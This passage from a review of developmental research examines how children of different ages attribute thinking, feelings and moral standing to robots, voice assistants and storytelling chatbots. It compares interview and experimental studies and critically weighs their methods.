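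Each child watched videos of 17 to 20 seconds. The Roomba crossed a carpet and turned at the furniture, Alexa answered a man's questions, and Nao recited lines from a film while gesturing. The researchers then asked about physical sensations, emotions, thought and how people should treat the device. Like Gray and colleagues, they looked at which answers were correlated to see how the children organised these ideas.

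The answers formed three clusters. One, which the researchers called experience, included hunger, pain, being tickled, fear and getting upset. Another, called mind, was close to agency and centred on thinking, knowing good from bad and choosing to move or talk. The third, moral treatment, concerned whether it was okay to hit or yell at the device.

The abilities children attributed to the devices clustered differently for each one. For Roomba, having feelings and choosing to move clustered with hunger and pain. For Alexa, having feelings and getting upset clustered with thinking and had little to do with bodily sensation. Children seem to have regarded Alexa as something that might think and have emotions without a body. Tamar Kushnir, one of the researchers, suggests in Duke University's *Roomba your pet and Alexa your friend* that children also had some idea of what each device is for.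 She describes Roomba as something that reacts, senses and perhaps wants things but lacks higher thought.

On the mind questions, children gave Nao an average of 1.19 and Alexa 1.06, which were not reliably different, and Roomba 0.66. A voice was enough for Alexa, a plain grey cylinder, to score about as high as Nao, a humanoid robot. On experience, Nao averaged 0.83 and Roomba 0.35. The accepted manuscript also prints 0.83 for Alexa, but this is almost certainly a slip, because in the accompanying tests Nao scored well above Alexa, and Alexa and Roomba did not reliably differ. If those comparisons were about equally precise, the test results imply an average of roughly 0.4 for Alexa.

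All the ratings fell with age. With each year of age, the experience rating was 0.18 to 0.25 points lower, depending on the device, and the mind rating was 0.16 lower. From age 4 to 11, a yearly fall of 0.16 adds up to more than a point on a scale of 0 to 3. The experience ratings fell fastest for Nao, but that may only be because they started higher, since ratings already close to 0 have little room to fall.

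Judgments about moral treatment fell by 0.14 with each year of age but barely differed between devices, with averages between 1.84 and 1.95. Some of the children's concern was probably about damaging the devices. One 10-year-old objected to yelling because it might break the microphone sensors, while another said that "the robot will actually feel really sad".

### Could the machine have done otherwise?

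Flanagan and colleagues also asked children whether machines can choose what they do. In one scenario, a Roomba programmed to clean only the bedroom was cleaning it, and children said whether it had to do this or could choose to do something else. Depending on the device, between 54% and 58% of children thought it could choose. The odds of this answer fell by 37% with each year of age. If half of 6-year-olds gave this answer, for example, about 39% of 7-year-olds and 28% of 8-year-olds would.

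In other scenarios, Roomba or Nao hurt someone's toe, or Alexa or Nao said something that made someone cry. Few children thought the machine had hurt the toe on purpose (3% for Roomba and 7% for Nao), and 24% thought Alexa had made someone cry on purpose. Yet 74% to 84% said the machine could have chosen not to do the harm. Children who rated a device higher on mind were more likely to say this. Only the answers of 4- to 9-year-olds leaned reliably toward the view that the machine had a choice, so by about age 10 children had begun to accept that a machine may be unable to avoid causing harm.

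The difference between the harmless and harmful cases may be partly due to the wording. In the harmless case, the machine was following an explicit program. In the harmful cases, it was doing its usual job when something went wrong. Nobody had programmed it to hurt anyone, so saying that it "had to" would have been odd.

Children's judgments of whether each device was more like a computer or a person did not change with age. On a scale from 0 (very like a computer) to 5 (very like a person), the average ratings were 2.08 for Nao, 1.07 for Alexa and 0.95 for Roomba. So even the youngest children, who attributed thoughts and feelings to these devices, rated all three as closer to computers than to people.

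Children's earlier contact with technology had no detectable effect on any of these judgments. This is a weak test of whether experience matters. Parents reported only how many of four kinds of device their child had used, not how often or for what. Most of the children (87%) had used at least one, and older children had used more, which makes the effect of exposure hard to separate from the effect of age. Studies that measure or change exposure more directly would be more likely to detect any effect.

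### Which attributions fade and which last

Experience fades more than the other kind of attribution, but it covers very different capacities. Hunger made up half of the experience rating in Reinecke and colleagues' third and fourth experiments, so a child who learns that robots don't eat will give a lower rating even if she hasn't changed her mind about whether they can be afraid. The adults in the second experiment did also reject fear, anger and happiness, since their average over all four capacities was only 0.34. Among children, it helps to look at biological and emotional capacities separately.

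Kim, Yi and Lee (2019), in *Between living and nonliving*, interviewed 120 South Korean children, 40 each aged 3, 4 and 5. None had previous experience with humanoid or animal robots. The children watched four videos of a woman with Vex, a humanoid robot 53 cm tall. In one, Vex stood still and produced meaningless syllables. In another, it stood still but held a conversation, with suitable facial expressions. In a third, it moved at random while producing the syllables, and in the fourth it moved while conversing. After each video the children said whether Vex was alive, whether it ate, grew and breathed, whether it was born or made, and whether it could think or feel happy or unhappy.

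Children attributed fewer biological traits to Vex with each year of age. They attributed fewer psychological traits at 4 than at 3, but not reliably fewer at 5 than at 4. Three-year-olds credited every version of Vex with thoughts and feelings, while 5-year-olds attributed the most to the version that moved and conversed.

When children judged whether Vex was alive, its movement also seemed to matter more at age 4 and its conversation more at 5. More than 70% of 5-year-olds called the moving, conversing robot alive, though most denied that it ate, grew or breathed. The 5-year-olds who attributed more psychological capacities to it were more likely to call it alive. The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with Severson and Carlson's report that children as young as 4 rarely call a robot alive. These children may have used "alive" to mean something like "has a mind", a variation on the ambiguity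 Carey found.

Two features of the experiment make its results on cues less certain. The responsive Vex spoke real sentences and the unresponsive one spoke nonsense, so intelligible speech may have mattered more than responsiveness. The children also always saw the plainest version first and the version that moved and conversed last. Kim and colleagues chose this order so that the richer version would not influence judgments of the plainer ones, but it may have encouraged children to attribute slightly more to each new version.

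In Italy, too, children did not simply attribute fewer emotions to robots as they got older. In *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 144 children aged 5, 7 and 9, who saw a picture of a person and a picture of either Nao or the more mechanical-looking Robovie. The children answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five each on perception, emotions, intentions and desires, imagination, and knowledge. On average, they credited the person with 4.6 of the five capacities in a category and the robots with 2.7.

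The 5-year-olds attributed more mental states to the robots than older children did, scoring them 0.44 higher than 7-year-olds did and 0.62 higher than 9-year-olds did. The 7- and 9-year-olds did not differ reliably. But 5-year-olds attributed fewer emotions to Nao than older children did. They attributed pleasant emotions to it but not anger, sadness or fear, and Manzi and colleagues suggest that they saw it as a good playmate. Imagination, such as pretending or making jokes, got the lowest ratings, and children did not rate either robot higher on it than the other at any age.

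Older children were also more sensitive to the robot's appearance. The 5-year-olds rated Nao above Robovie only for perception and knowledge. By 9, children rated Nao higher in every category except imagination. Children seem to give more weight to a human-like body as they get older, which could be a form of recalibration. A fixed tracker could also explain the result if the robots made different impressions at every age and older children were better at expressing the difference in yes-or-no answers.

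Children seem to attribute thinking and deciding to machines more persistently than other mental abilities. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), children attributed about as much agency to an AI called SmartBot as to a human called Ms. Shelby, but less experience. Neither rating depended on the child's age. The researchers suggest that a program without a physical body may blur the line between machine and human, weakening or delaying the usual decline with age. The paper also cites earlier research in which 4- to 8-year-olds attributed as much agency to a smart speaker as to a person in the room, but less experience.

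### When human-like robots become creepy

If older children stop expecting machines to have minds, a machine that seems to have one may start to bother them. Adults often dislike robots that look almost but not quite human, a pattern known as the uncanny valley. One explanation is that people inherit an aversion to faces that look wrong, perhaps because such faces could be a sign of disease. Another is that people learn what machines are like and feel uneasy when one seems different. The unease should appear in young children if it is inherited, but only later if it is learned.

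In *Creepiness Creeps In*, Brink, Gray and Wellman (2019) showed 240 children and teenagers aged 3 to 18 a 16-second video of Kaspar, a robot with a human-like face, moving its head. Half saw it from the front, while the other half saw only the wires and electrical parts at the back and could not tell that it had a face. The children said whether the robot was nice or creepy and whether it made them feel happy or weird. They then rated its mental capacities, and afterwards did the same for a second robot, Nao, which served as a baseline.

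Young children found the face no creepier than the wiring. A statistically reliable difference appeared at about age 9 and kept growing until 16. The feeling may begin before 9, since a sample of this size can't detect a gradual change until it is large enough. *Children's Responding to Humanlike Agents Reflects an Uncanny Valley* (2019) reports an uncanny valley in 80 children aged 5 to 10, so some children may develop it earlier, at least with other characters.

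The link between creepiness and mind also changed with age. At 4, children who thought a robot had more of a mind found it much less creepy (a standardised coefficient of −0.55). The association was weaker at 9 (−0.23) and no longer reliable from 10. At 16 the estimate was positive but too uncertain to support a conclusion. *Feeling robots and human zombies* found a positive association among adults. Adults may find such a robot creepy because it contradicts their idea of a machine, whereas preschoolers may see it as good company.

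This is evidence against an inherited aversion that works from early childhood. It is weaker evidence against the fixed tracker, because children and adults could get the same impression of a mind from Kaspar's face and differ only in what they have learned to expect of machines. The findings are also correlational, and Brink and colleagues did not test whether changing a child's beliefs about robot minds would make a robot more or less creepy.

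### Between living and non-living

Children who say that a robot thinks but does not breathe might be confused, or the choice between living and non-living might not fit what they believe. In 2004, Peter Kahn and colleagues proposed that robots with personalities are giving rise to a new ontological category, which is one of the broadest classes people sort things into, such as living things or artifacts. Under this proposal, children treat social robots as something other than alive or not alive.

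Severson and Carlson set out what evidence the proposal would need. Children's attributions would have to cut across the existing categories and be sincere, not pretend play. Children might also see robots' capacities as matching ours in function but not in structure, such as by saying that a robot has a brain, but not one like a human's. The attributions should not disappear with age, because that would suggest that they were early mistakes. Children who grow up with more sophisticated robots should be more likely than earlier generations to see them as unique subjects.

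The interviews support the idea that children give robots traits from more than one category. In Korea, 4- and 5-year-olds denied that Vex had bodily needs but often said it could feel and think. In the United States, children said that Nao was more like a computer than a person but still attributed some thoughts and feelings to it. In an older study that Severson and Carlson cite, 5-year-olds said that people have brains and robots do not, while 7- and 11-year-olds said that a robot does have a brain, though not quite like a person's.

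The evidence is divided on whether the attributions last. Adults in Reinecke and colleagues' study still attributed substantial agency to the robot, but almost no experience. Many adults may already have the new category if it consists of things that think without feeling, but most people seem to stop using it as they grow up if it consists of things that also have feelings.

Children could also give these answers without having a new category. A child may take each question separately, deciding that a machine that talks can probably think and that a machine made of plastic can't be hungry. Flanagan and colleagues concluded that children have separate beliefs about each type of device rather than a single theory of robots. To show that a category exists, researchers would need to find that children reason with it, which none of these interviews tested. For example, after learning something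 new about one robot, children should expect it to be true of other robots but not of people or toasters.

The questions made it hard for children to express a new category, because they gave them no way to answer "neither". Kim and colleagues asked whether Vex was alive or not alive, and Flanagan and colleagues asked whether a device was more like a computer or a person.

### How far to trust the answers

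Young children tend to say yes to adults' questions. Since a "no" scores 0 and any "yes" scores at least 1, this habit would raise their ratings of every machine, and the ratings would fall as the children grew out of it. Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The habit may also help explain why the yes-or-no answers about harm in Reinecke and colleagues' first experiment did not distinguish a boy from a toy bear.

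The youngest children showed signs of this bias toward answering yes. Most of the Korean 3-year-olds said that Vex ate, grew and breathed, but most correctly chose "made" when Kim and colleagues asked whether it was born or made, a question that could not be answered with a yes. Even so, many of the same children said that Vex was alive when asked to choose between alive and not alive.

A yes-bias probably does not explain the whole decline with age. In Manzi and colleagues' interviews, 5-year-olds said yes more often than older children about robots but less often about the person. Random guessing would not explain this either, because it would average 2.5 out of 5, and the reported differences imply that 5-year-olds gave the robots about 3. Flanagan and colleagues also found a decline with age on the choice questions, where neither option was a yes. In Brink and colleagues' research, even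 the youngest children used the scale selectively, rating Nao as less creepy than either view of Kaspar.

It is harder to know what children mean by the words. Adults say a slow computer is "thinking" without supposing it has thoughts. "On purpose" is similarly ambiguous. Older children were more likely to say a machine had carried out its harmless program on purpose, but less likely to think it had any choice. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that the older children meant "by design", while younger children may have meant "because it wanted to". If so, the same words measured different beliefs at different ages.

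Brink and colleagues tested whether a separate group of 20 three-year-olds understood "creepy" and "weird". When shown an ordinary toy and a strange one, 95% correctly picked the strange toy as creepy, and 85% picked it as the one that made them feel weird. For "think", "know" and "feel", the researchers rely on evidence that preschoolers use these words appropriately. But a child can use "think" correctly about people and still apply it to more things than an adult would. As the child grows older, they could start using the word more narrowly without changing their idea of the robot.

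Festerling and Siraj take this worry further. If children who grow up with talking devices have their own idea of what is distinctively human, researchers who say these children anthropomorphize a voice assistant may be applying an adult standard. A child who calls Alexa a good talker may not be treating it as a person. This is a reason to ask children to explain their answers. One 6-year-old told Flanagan and colleagues that Alexa can't get upset. Her reason was that she had tried it, and Alexa had answered that it wasn't sure about that. We learn more from her explanation than from a score of 0, since she had evidently tested the idea and changed or confirmed her view.

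The wording of a question can also suggest ideas to a child, as Piaget warned. Flanagan and colleagues asked whether Nao would feel hungry if it did not eat breakfast, which might suggest to a 4-year-old that Nao usually eats breakfast.

All of these studies compared people of different ages at one time, so some of the differences they found may come from generation rather than age. Reinecke and colleagues' adults were in their thirties on average and had grown up before smart speakers existed. Brink and colleagues interviewed children in 2015 and 2016, so their 16-year-olds were born around 2000 and their 4-year-olds more than a decade later. Brink and Wellman (2017) suggest that children who grow up with humanoid robots may never come to find them creepy. Repeating the same interview with a new group of 9-year-olds every few years would help test this, because a purely developmental change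 should appear at about the same age each time.

The children judged pictures and videos. Manzi and colleagues used photographs, Reinecke and colleagues used cartoons, and the Kaspar video showed only a moving head. None of these machines could respond to the child, although a contingent response is one of the cues infants are most sensitive to. Children who see a photograph of Robovie have much less evidence to judge by than children who play with it. They might attribute more mental abilities to a live machine if it answered them, or fewer if it broke down or ignored them. Flanagan and colleagues also told children that each device was "a robot" and explained what it did, so the answers may partly reflect what children think of robots in general.

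## Experiments in which children talk or play with a machine

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 90 American children spend about 15 minutes each with the robot Robovie in person, then interviewed each child for 50 minutes. Thirty of the children were 9 years old, thirty were 12 and thirty were 15. Years later, Italian children judged Robovie from a photograph.

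### Robovie and the closet

Robovie greeted each child by name, offered to shake hands and gave a short tour of an aquarium. It complimented the child on "orange" shoes that were not orange, then apologised and said it couldn't see colours well. Later they played I Spy, a guessing game, and Robovie asked for a hug. Of the children, 97% shook hands with it and 94% hugged it.

Midway through the next round, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie that nobody needed it any more and that it had to go into the closet. Robovie said this was unfair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that the game didn't matter to it. Robovie answered that it did matter, that the remark had hurt its feelings and that it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter led it into the closet anyway.

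A hidden operator controlled Robovie over a wireless network. The robot could not have managed such a session alone, and the operator could give every child nearly the same session. Late in the interview, the interviewer mentioned another child who thought that someone at a nearby computer was controlling the robot. Of the 90 children, 81% disagreed with that child, and this share did not vary with age.

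The interviews produced these percentages:

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93 | 73 | 70 | 79 |
| It was interested in the aquarium | 90 | 73 | 63 | 76 |
| It can be sad | 70 | 73 | 46 | 64 |
| It has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| It could be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| I could trust it with a secret | 60 | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| I might go to it for comfort if I were sad | 53 | 60 | 52 | 55 |
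| Putting it in the closet was not all right | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Stopping its turn was not all right | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
| A person cannot own it | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A person cannot sell it | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| It should get paid for teaching all day | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| It should have a vote in US presidential elections | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |

The 9- and 12-year-olds did not differ reliably in how much mental life they attributed to the robot Robovie overall, but the 15-year-olds attributed less than the younger children did as a group. The 15-year-olds were also divided among themselves. When Kahn and colleagues grouped children by their whole pattern of answers, 14 of the thirty 15-year-olds fell into a group that gave Robovie low to moderate scores on everything, compared with 11 of the sixty younger children. Another 12 of the 15-year-olds belonged to groups that credited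 it with a rich mental and social life.

Kahn and colleagues raise the possibility that adolescents are the most sceptical age group, but they interviewed no adults. Adults in Reinecke and colleagues' research attributed almost no feeling to a robot, which makes this doubtful, although those adults were judging a cartoon.

In their moral judgments, children placed Robovie between a person and a thing. 54% objected to putting Robovie in the closet, 98% objected to putting a person there, and none objected to putting a broom there. Kahn and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which required a child to object, to still object if the practice were another country's custom, and to give a reason based on fairness or well-being. By this standard, 31% of the children reasoned morally about Robovie and 74% about a person.

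When asked whether Robovie was a living being, the children could also give an in-between answer, which the American children judging Alexa and the Korean children judging Vex could not. Of these children, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and the other 38% would not choose, describing Robovie as in between or as fitting neither category. Such answers are better evidence for a new category than mixed answers to yes-or-no questions, though a child may also say "in between" when unsure.

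It is hard to tell what produced these answers. Every child had the same session, so no group met a quieter Robovie or one that went into the closet without complaint. The children had also just heard the robot say that its feelings were hurt, and some may have believed it. A person was choosing when and how Robovie responded, so children who sensed a mind behind the well-timed replies were correct, but they attributed that person's mind to the robot.

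### Two people and two smart speakers called Paisia

Unlike two people, two smart speakers in the same home can draw on one store of information, so telling something to one can change what the other does. Young children may not expect this. Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023) used this difference in *Theory of AI Mind* to test whether children reason about a talking device as they would about a person.

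They adapted a standard false-belief task. In the best-known version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who understand that Sally now has a false belief say that she will look in the basket. The new version used videos of a man called Scotty:

1. In an office, Scotty tells someone or something called Paisia that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". Paisia agrees to remember this and plays the song when he asks for his favourite.
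2. In the dining room, he tells a second Paisia that his favourite is actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider", and this Paisia plays that song.
3. He returns to the office and asks the first Paisia for his favourite song. The video stops, and the viewer predicts which song will play.

Some viewers saw two different-looking women named Paisia, and others saw two smart speakers named Paisia that looked different but had the same voice. The first woman should play the first song, because she never heard Scotty change his mind. The first speaker should play the second song if the speakers share information.

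The 57 adults reliably chose the first song for the women and the second for the speakers. More than half had no smart speaker at home, and owning several made no detectable difference, so they had probably learned about connected devices elsewhere. Dietz and colleagues rightly put words such as "belief" in quotation marks when writing about the speakers, since an adult can expect two speakers to update together without thinking that either believes anything, just as changing a password on one computer changes it on another.

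The 131 children, aged 3 to 8, answered in much the same way about the two speakers as about the two women. In the version with the women, older children chose the first song more often, and children's choices were closely correlated with their scores on ordinary false-belief questions (a correlation of 0.66). By age 5, children expected each speaker to go on "believing" what Scotty had told it, even though the two had identical voices. The oldest children's answers about the speakers seemed to begin to vary with whether their family had connected speakers at home, but the effect was not statistically reliable.

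Dietz and colleagues conclude that children first make sense of these devices using what they know about human agents. The children's mistake supports this. They probably did not learn it from watching connected speakers, which would have taught them the opposite. But they would make it if they thought of each speaker as a separate individual who knows only what it has heard.

However, a child who thinks a speaker just stores whatever people say to it, like a notebook, would give the same answer as a child who thinks it has a mind. If Scotty wrote one song in an office notebook and another in a dining room notebook, the office notebook would still contain the first song. A third version of the task, with two unconnected recorders, might help to separate these two explanations.

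### Making up stories with generative AI

Robovie needed an operator to hold a conversation, but generative AI can compose its own replies. Several researchers have had children make up stories with it, an activity that involves taking turns. In *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?*, Xu, Thomas and colleagues (2025) ran a storytelling experiment with 119 children aged 4 to 8 to compare how children perceive and communicate with AI and with humans.

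In *Empathy or Utility*, Zhang and Xu (2025) randomly assigned 80 children aged 4 to 8 to tell a story with either a person or an AI, then asked how people should treat that partner and why. The children thought that both deserved good treatment, the person because of their needs and feelings and the AI because it was useful. They also denied that the AI had feelings or basic physical needs.

Kahn and colleagues had worried about this problem. In earlier research on the robot dog AIBO, many children said it would be wrong to throw the dog away, but people might say the same of an expensive computer. The Robovie interviewers therefore asked for reasons. The justifications for keeping Robovie out of the closet mainly concerned its welfare (50%) and fairness to it (35%), rather than its usefulness.

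Children aged 4 to 8 said a storytelling AI had no feelings, while most 9- and 12-year-olds said the robot Robovie did. Children usually attribute feelings to machines less as they get older. The reversal here is more likely due to the machines than to the children's ages, because Robovie had a body, gave hugs and pleaded not to be put in the closet.

Results can differ even when the tasks and ages are similar. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), 23 children aged 5 and 6 made up stories with Fluffo, a cartoon red panda with an expressive face. GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, generated Fluffo's replies, and a researcher checked each one before the children heard it. The children told stories with Fluffo alone, with a parent alone and then with both.

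Afterwards they answered yes-or-no questions from the questionnaire that Manzi and colleagues had used with photographs of robots. They gave Fluffo an average of 4.4 out of 5 for knowing and learning, 4.0 for seeing and hearing, 3.7 for imagination and 3.6 for emotions. Parents averaged between 4.6 and 5.0 in each category. The robots in the Italian photographs had averaged 2.7.

Live conversation may not explain the gap, because the children, the countries and the machines also differed. The scores also give little information about degree, because this questionnaire did not follow each yes with "how much", as the version in *Shall I Trust You?* does. A child who thinks Fluffo understands a little gets the same score as one who thinks it understands as well as her mother does.

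Kim and colleagues also recorded activity at the front of the brain with a cap that shines near-infrared light through the skull to estimate changes in blood oxygen. Eighteen children gave usable recordings. The researchers were interested in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people think about what someone else knows or intends. Children who thought Fluffo could see and hear more showed more activity on the right side of this region when they were alone with Fluffo (a correlation of 0.68) and less when a parent joined in (−0.66). There was no link when children were with only the parent.

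Kim and colleagues suggest that a child who thinks the chatbot can perceive works harder to understand it, and that a parent does some of this work for the child. This is a reasonable guess, but the two correlations together support it less than they seem to, because the researchers measured activity in each session against the average for all three. A higher reading in one session therefore tends to go with lower readings in the others. The session with both partners also always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new.

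Children with more activity in this region when alone with Fluffo also tended to report feeling more scared at the end. The researchers present this finding as exploratory, and the average "scared" rating was only 1.27 on a scale of 1 to 4.

Children whose answers attributed more to Fluffo did not take more turns in conversation with it, and they were no more likely to choose it as a partner for next time. With so few children, only a fairly strong link between answers and behaviour would have been detectable.

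### Where the results agree

Goldman, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s attribution of mental states to humans and social robots*, also found that children's judgments about robots varied with the kind of question. They used the Theory of Mind Scale, a set of short scenarios that test whether a child can work out what a character wants, thinks or knows. Four-year-olds did the scale and an interview, and performed similarly whether the main character was a person or the robot Nao. In a second experiment, 5-year-olds heard the scenarios with figurines of humanoid robots and attributed mental states to the robots much as they did to humans. But when the researchers asked which biological, psychological and sensory properties belong to people, robots, animals and artifacts, the children did not treat robots as human-like.

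The wording of the scenarios may explain much of this. A scenario about what a robot thinks presupposes that it thinks, and a child who doubts this has no good way to say so. Children can follow such a story just as adults can infer which object a robot "prefers". Goldman and colleagues note that preschoolers extend this reasoning to robots particularly when the scenarios are child-friendly. Manzi and colleagues found that Italian preschoolers who watched Robovie on video, with less of a story to go on, did not infer a preference from its gaze.

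*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026), the broadest survey of research on chatbots, reviews 35 studies published between 2022 and 2025. Twenty reported that children formed a social tie with a chatbot, treating it as a friend, teacher or playmate. In twelve, children explained a chatbot's failures in human terms, for instance by saying that a silent chatbot was tired, hungry or not listening.

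Eight studies reported what Jayathilake and Ma call "dual consciousness": a child knows that people programmed the chatbot but still asks about its favourite colour or whether it is happy. The 5-year-olds who attributed beliefs to robots in a story, but not human properties in an interview, showed a similar pattern. Researchers using different chatbots and tasks have found that children treat machines socially, and that at least some of these children know well that they are dealing with a machine.

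Jayathilake and Ma sorted findings into themes without combining them into an overall estimate, so their review doesn't show how many children do this or how strong the tendency is. A theme that appears in twenty studies may describe most of the children in them or just a few memorable ones. Most of the research took place in one or a few short sessions, and few children under 6 took part, although that age group attributes the most to robots in interviews.

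Jayathilake and Ma draw conclusions about age from a small collection of studies. For example, they report, based on two studies, that the idea of a chatbot as both man-made and autonomous appears in early and middle childhood but not in adolescence. Their claim that deliberate abuse of chatbots is specific to adolescence is based on one study. With so few studies, an idea or behavior may seem absent at some ages only because no one looked for it.

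Jayathilake and Ma are more convincing when they argue that a machine needn't look human for children to anthropomorphize it. In ten of the studies, children anthropomorphized characters such as an emu, a penguin, a tree or a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma infer that conversation alone may be enough. But several of these characters also had agency cues, such as cartoon faces or movements timed to their speech. American children's answers about Alexa are better evidence for the inference, because Alexa has neither of these cues.

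### Are the children pretending?

Jayathilake and Ma describe dual consciousness as a suspension of disbelief, which is close to Clark's view that people who socialise with computers are knowingly playing along. Kahn and colleagues illustrate Clark's idea with *King Lear*. An audience can care about Lear without trying to warn the actor about his daughters. A child might feel sorry for Robovie in the same way. This reading fits Fluffo even better, because the researchers introduced it as a character who lived in the nearby mountains. A child who says that Fluffo can be sad may be talking about the red panda in the story rather than a computer program.

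Kahn and colleagues reply that the children largely stood by their views for over an hour, even when the interviewer pressed them to explain, and that their behaviour matched their answers. This is not very strong evidence, since an audience can also stay absorbed in a play for hours.

Severson's doctoral research (2010) offers evidence that children are not just pretending when they say a robot can feel. Severson studied 7- and 10-year-olds with Pleo, a robot dinosaur. When a child said that Pleo could feel, Severson asked whether the child had to pretend that this was so. Children asked the same question about a stuffed dog said they were pretending, which shows that children will admit to pretending when they are. But those who attributed social and moral qualities to Pleo said they were not pretending. However, Pleo reacts to touch, so a child may say without pretending that it "feels"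 a hand, meaning only that it detects the hand as an automatic door detects a visitor.

Severson and Woodard studied whether children who pretend more also anthropomorphize more. They asked 90 children (aged 5, 7 and 9) questions such as whether a robot knows what it is, whether a television has feelings and whether the wind does things on purpose. They also asked whether the children had ever pretended to be an animal, another person or a machine, and whether they had an imaginary companion.

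Children who had pretended to be more of these things attributed more inner life to non-human things, whatever their age. The link was modest, with a standardised coefficient of 0.28 overall and 0.24 for technology and inanimate nature. Children with an invisible friend also attributed more inner life to technology and nature than children whose companion was a toy.

Severson and Woodard interpret this in a way that does not support the pretence objection. They propose that pretending to be a doctor, inventing a friend and wondering what a robot feels all involve imagining another point of view. People also do this when they think about one another. Children with invisible friends tend to do better on tests of understanding other people's minds, but that is no reason to think they only pretend that other people have minds. A child can come to a sincere belief partly by imagining.

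The correlation fits both interpretations, since children who love pretending may also treat a questionnaire as a game. But the details do not support a simple version of the objection. Children who had pretended to be machines did not give technology and nature reliably higher ratings than those who hadn't, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. Ratings of technology and nature also averaged only 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 3, so most of the children were not playing a game in which everything has a mind.

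Researchers need to know how pretence differs from belief before they can separate the two. Langland-Hassan argues in *What it is to pretend* that a person's beliefs, desires and intentions are enough to distinguish pretending from sincerity, without a special intention to pretend. A 3-year-old who crawls about saying "meow" is pretending to be a cat, but her sounds and movements do not settle what she believes. Similarly, a child's hug does not settle what the child believes about a robot.

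Severson and Carlson suggested more direct tests. Researchers could ask children to sort robots, people and dolls into "pretend", "real" or both, and check how firmly children hold to what they say. A child who had built or operated a robot, and so given it its character, should be more inclined to treat it as pretend play than a child who encountered it ready-made.

Another approach is to reward children for honest answers. In the dissertation *Make-Believe and Machine Minds*, Sweezy (2025) asked 45 children aged 3 to 5 about the mental states of a child, a robot or a doll. The children then answered again after being promised a prize for saying what they actually believed. If those judging the robot had been pretending, their attributions should have fallen. Overall, the prize did not change children's answers. Those who understood false beliefs even attributed more the second time, whichever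 of the three they were judging. Garmon, Sweezy and Severson (2026), in *People, Robots, and Dolls*, report the same link, but two of the three researchers were the dissertation's author and supervisor, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

The result for the doll makes the experiment less decisive. A doll is the most obvious thing to pretend about, yet the prize did not reduce what children attributed to it. Either the children sincerely thought the doll had a mind, or the prize did not reveal their real beliefs. Some may have assumed that an adult who repeats the questions and offers a prize wants more enthusiastic answers. Severson's question about Pleo did distinguish a toy from a robot, but the children were older.

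Behaviour is also inconclusive. Robovie asked for the hug, and most children would probably have agreed in a laboratory where adults were making many requests of them. When the experimenter put Robovie in the closet, only about 4% of children said anything, though 54% later said that it was wrong. They may have been reluctant to contradict an adult, or found it easier to object once an interviewer asked. Without a comparison group who watched the same thing happen to a person, we can't know how much protest to expect.

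Brain activity has the same weakness as evidence. Severson and Woodard cite research in which animated shapes activated the brain network that people use to think about minds, although adults do not believe that shapes have minds. A child absorbed in a story with Fluffo could show the same activity while knowing that Fluffo is make-believe.

Actions that require the child to give something up should be more informative. Reinecke and colleagues intended their token game to work this way, but some of the children gave tokens to a rock. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge an even harder case, in which a preacher speaks of God's love every Sunday while hiding serious doubts for years. Someone could similarly treat a robot as a friend without ever believing that it was one.

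## Whether exposure, explanation and time pressure change the judgment

The evidence on age comes from comparing different people, such as 5-year-olds with 9-year-olds or children with adults. These comparisons can't show whether an experience changes someone's judgment, because they don't follow the same people before and after it. Comparisons between countries have the same limitation. If people in one country attribute more feeling to robots than people in another do, they may have learned to, but they may also have different robots in mind or use the word "feeling" differently.

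In an intervention, researchers randomly choose which people get an experience and which don't, so the experience is the likely cause of any later difference between the groups. In a repeated-measures design, researchers question the same people more than once to see whether their answers change. To demonstrate recalibration convincingly, researchers would combine the two designs, question people again months later, and test them on a machine they had not encountered during the study. Most of the research has only some of these features.

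### Children who already know about robots

For a master's thesis, *Searching for Signs of Intelligent Life*, Bernstein (2006) studied 60 children aged 4 to 7 at a museum in Pittsburgh. The children saw pictures of a person, a cat, a plant, a doll, a computer, a calculator, a humanoid robot and a wheeled rover. For each question, such as which can plan or which need food or water, they put a penny on every picture that fitted. They put almost no pennies on the doll, so they weren't simply saying yes to everything.

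Parents reported whether their child had robot toys, books or videos, had built a robot, or had visited a robot exhibit. Bernstein gave a point for each and called the 26 children with three or more points experienced. These children attributed about 3.5 of five kinds of intelligence (thinking, learning, remembering, planning and adding numbers) to the humanoid robot, while the other 34 attributed about 2.5. The difference was similar for the rover. The experienced children did not attribute more biological traits to either robot, and both groups rated the cat about the same.

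Bernstein concluded that children with little experience of robots judge a robot's intelligence by whether they think it is alive, while experienced children draw on what they know about robots. The evidence is weak. Among the less experienced children, those who called the humanoid alive attributed 3.6 kinds of intelligence to it, against 1.9 for those who did not. Among the experienced children, the figures were 4.1 and 3.1. The second gap is smaller, but a direct test found no reliable difference between the two gaps. After Bernstein accounted for whether children thought the robot was alive, experience had only a marginal effect on their intelligence ratings.

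This research led to a 2008 article by Bernstein and Kevin Crowley. Severson and Carlson summarise the article as showing that experienced children are less likely to call a robot alive, but the thesis does not support that part of their summary. In the thesis, 13 of the 26 experienced children called the humanoid alive, compared with 12 of the 34 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

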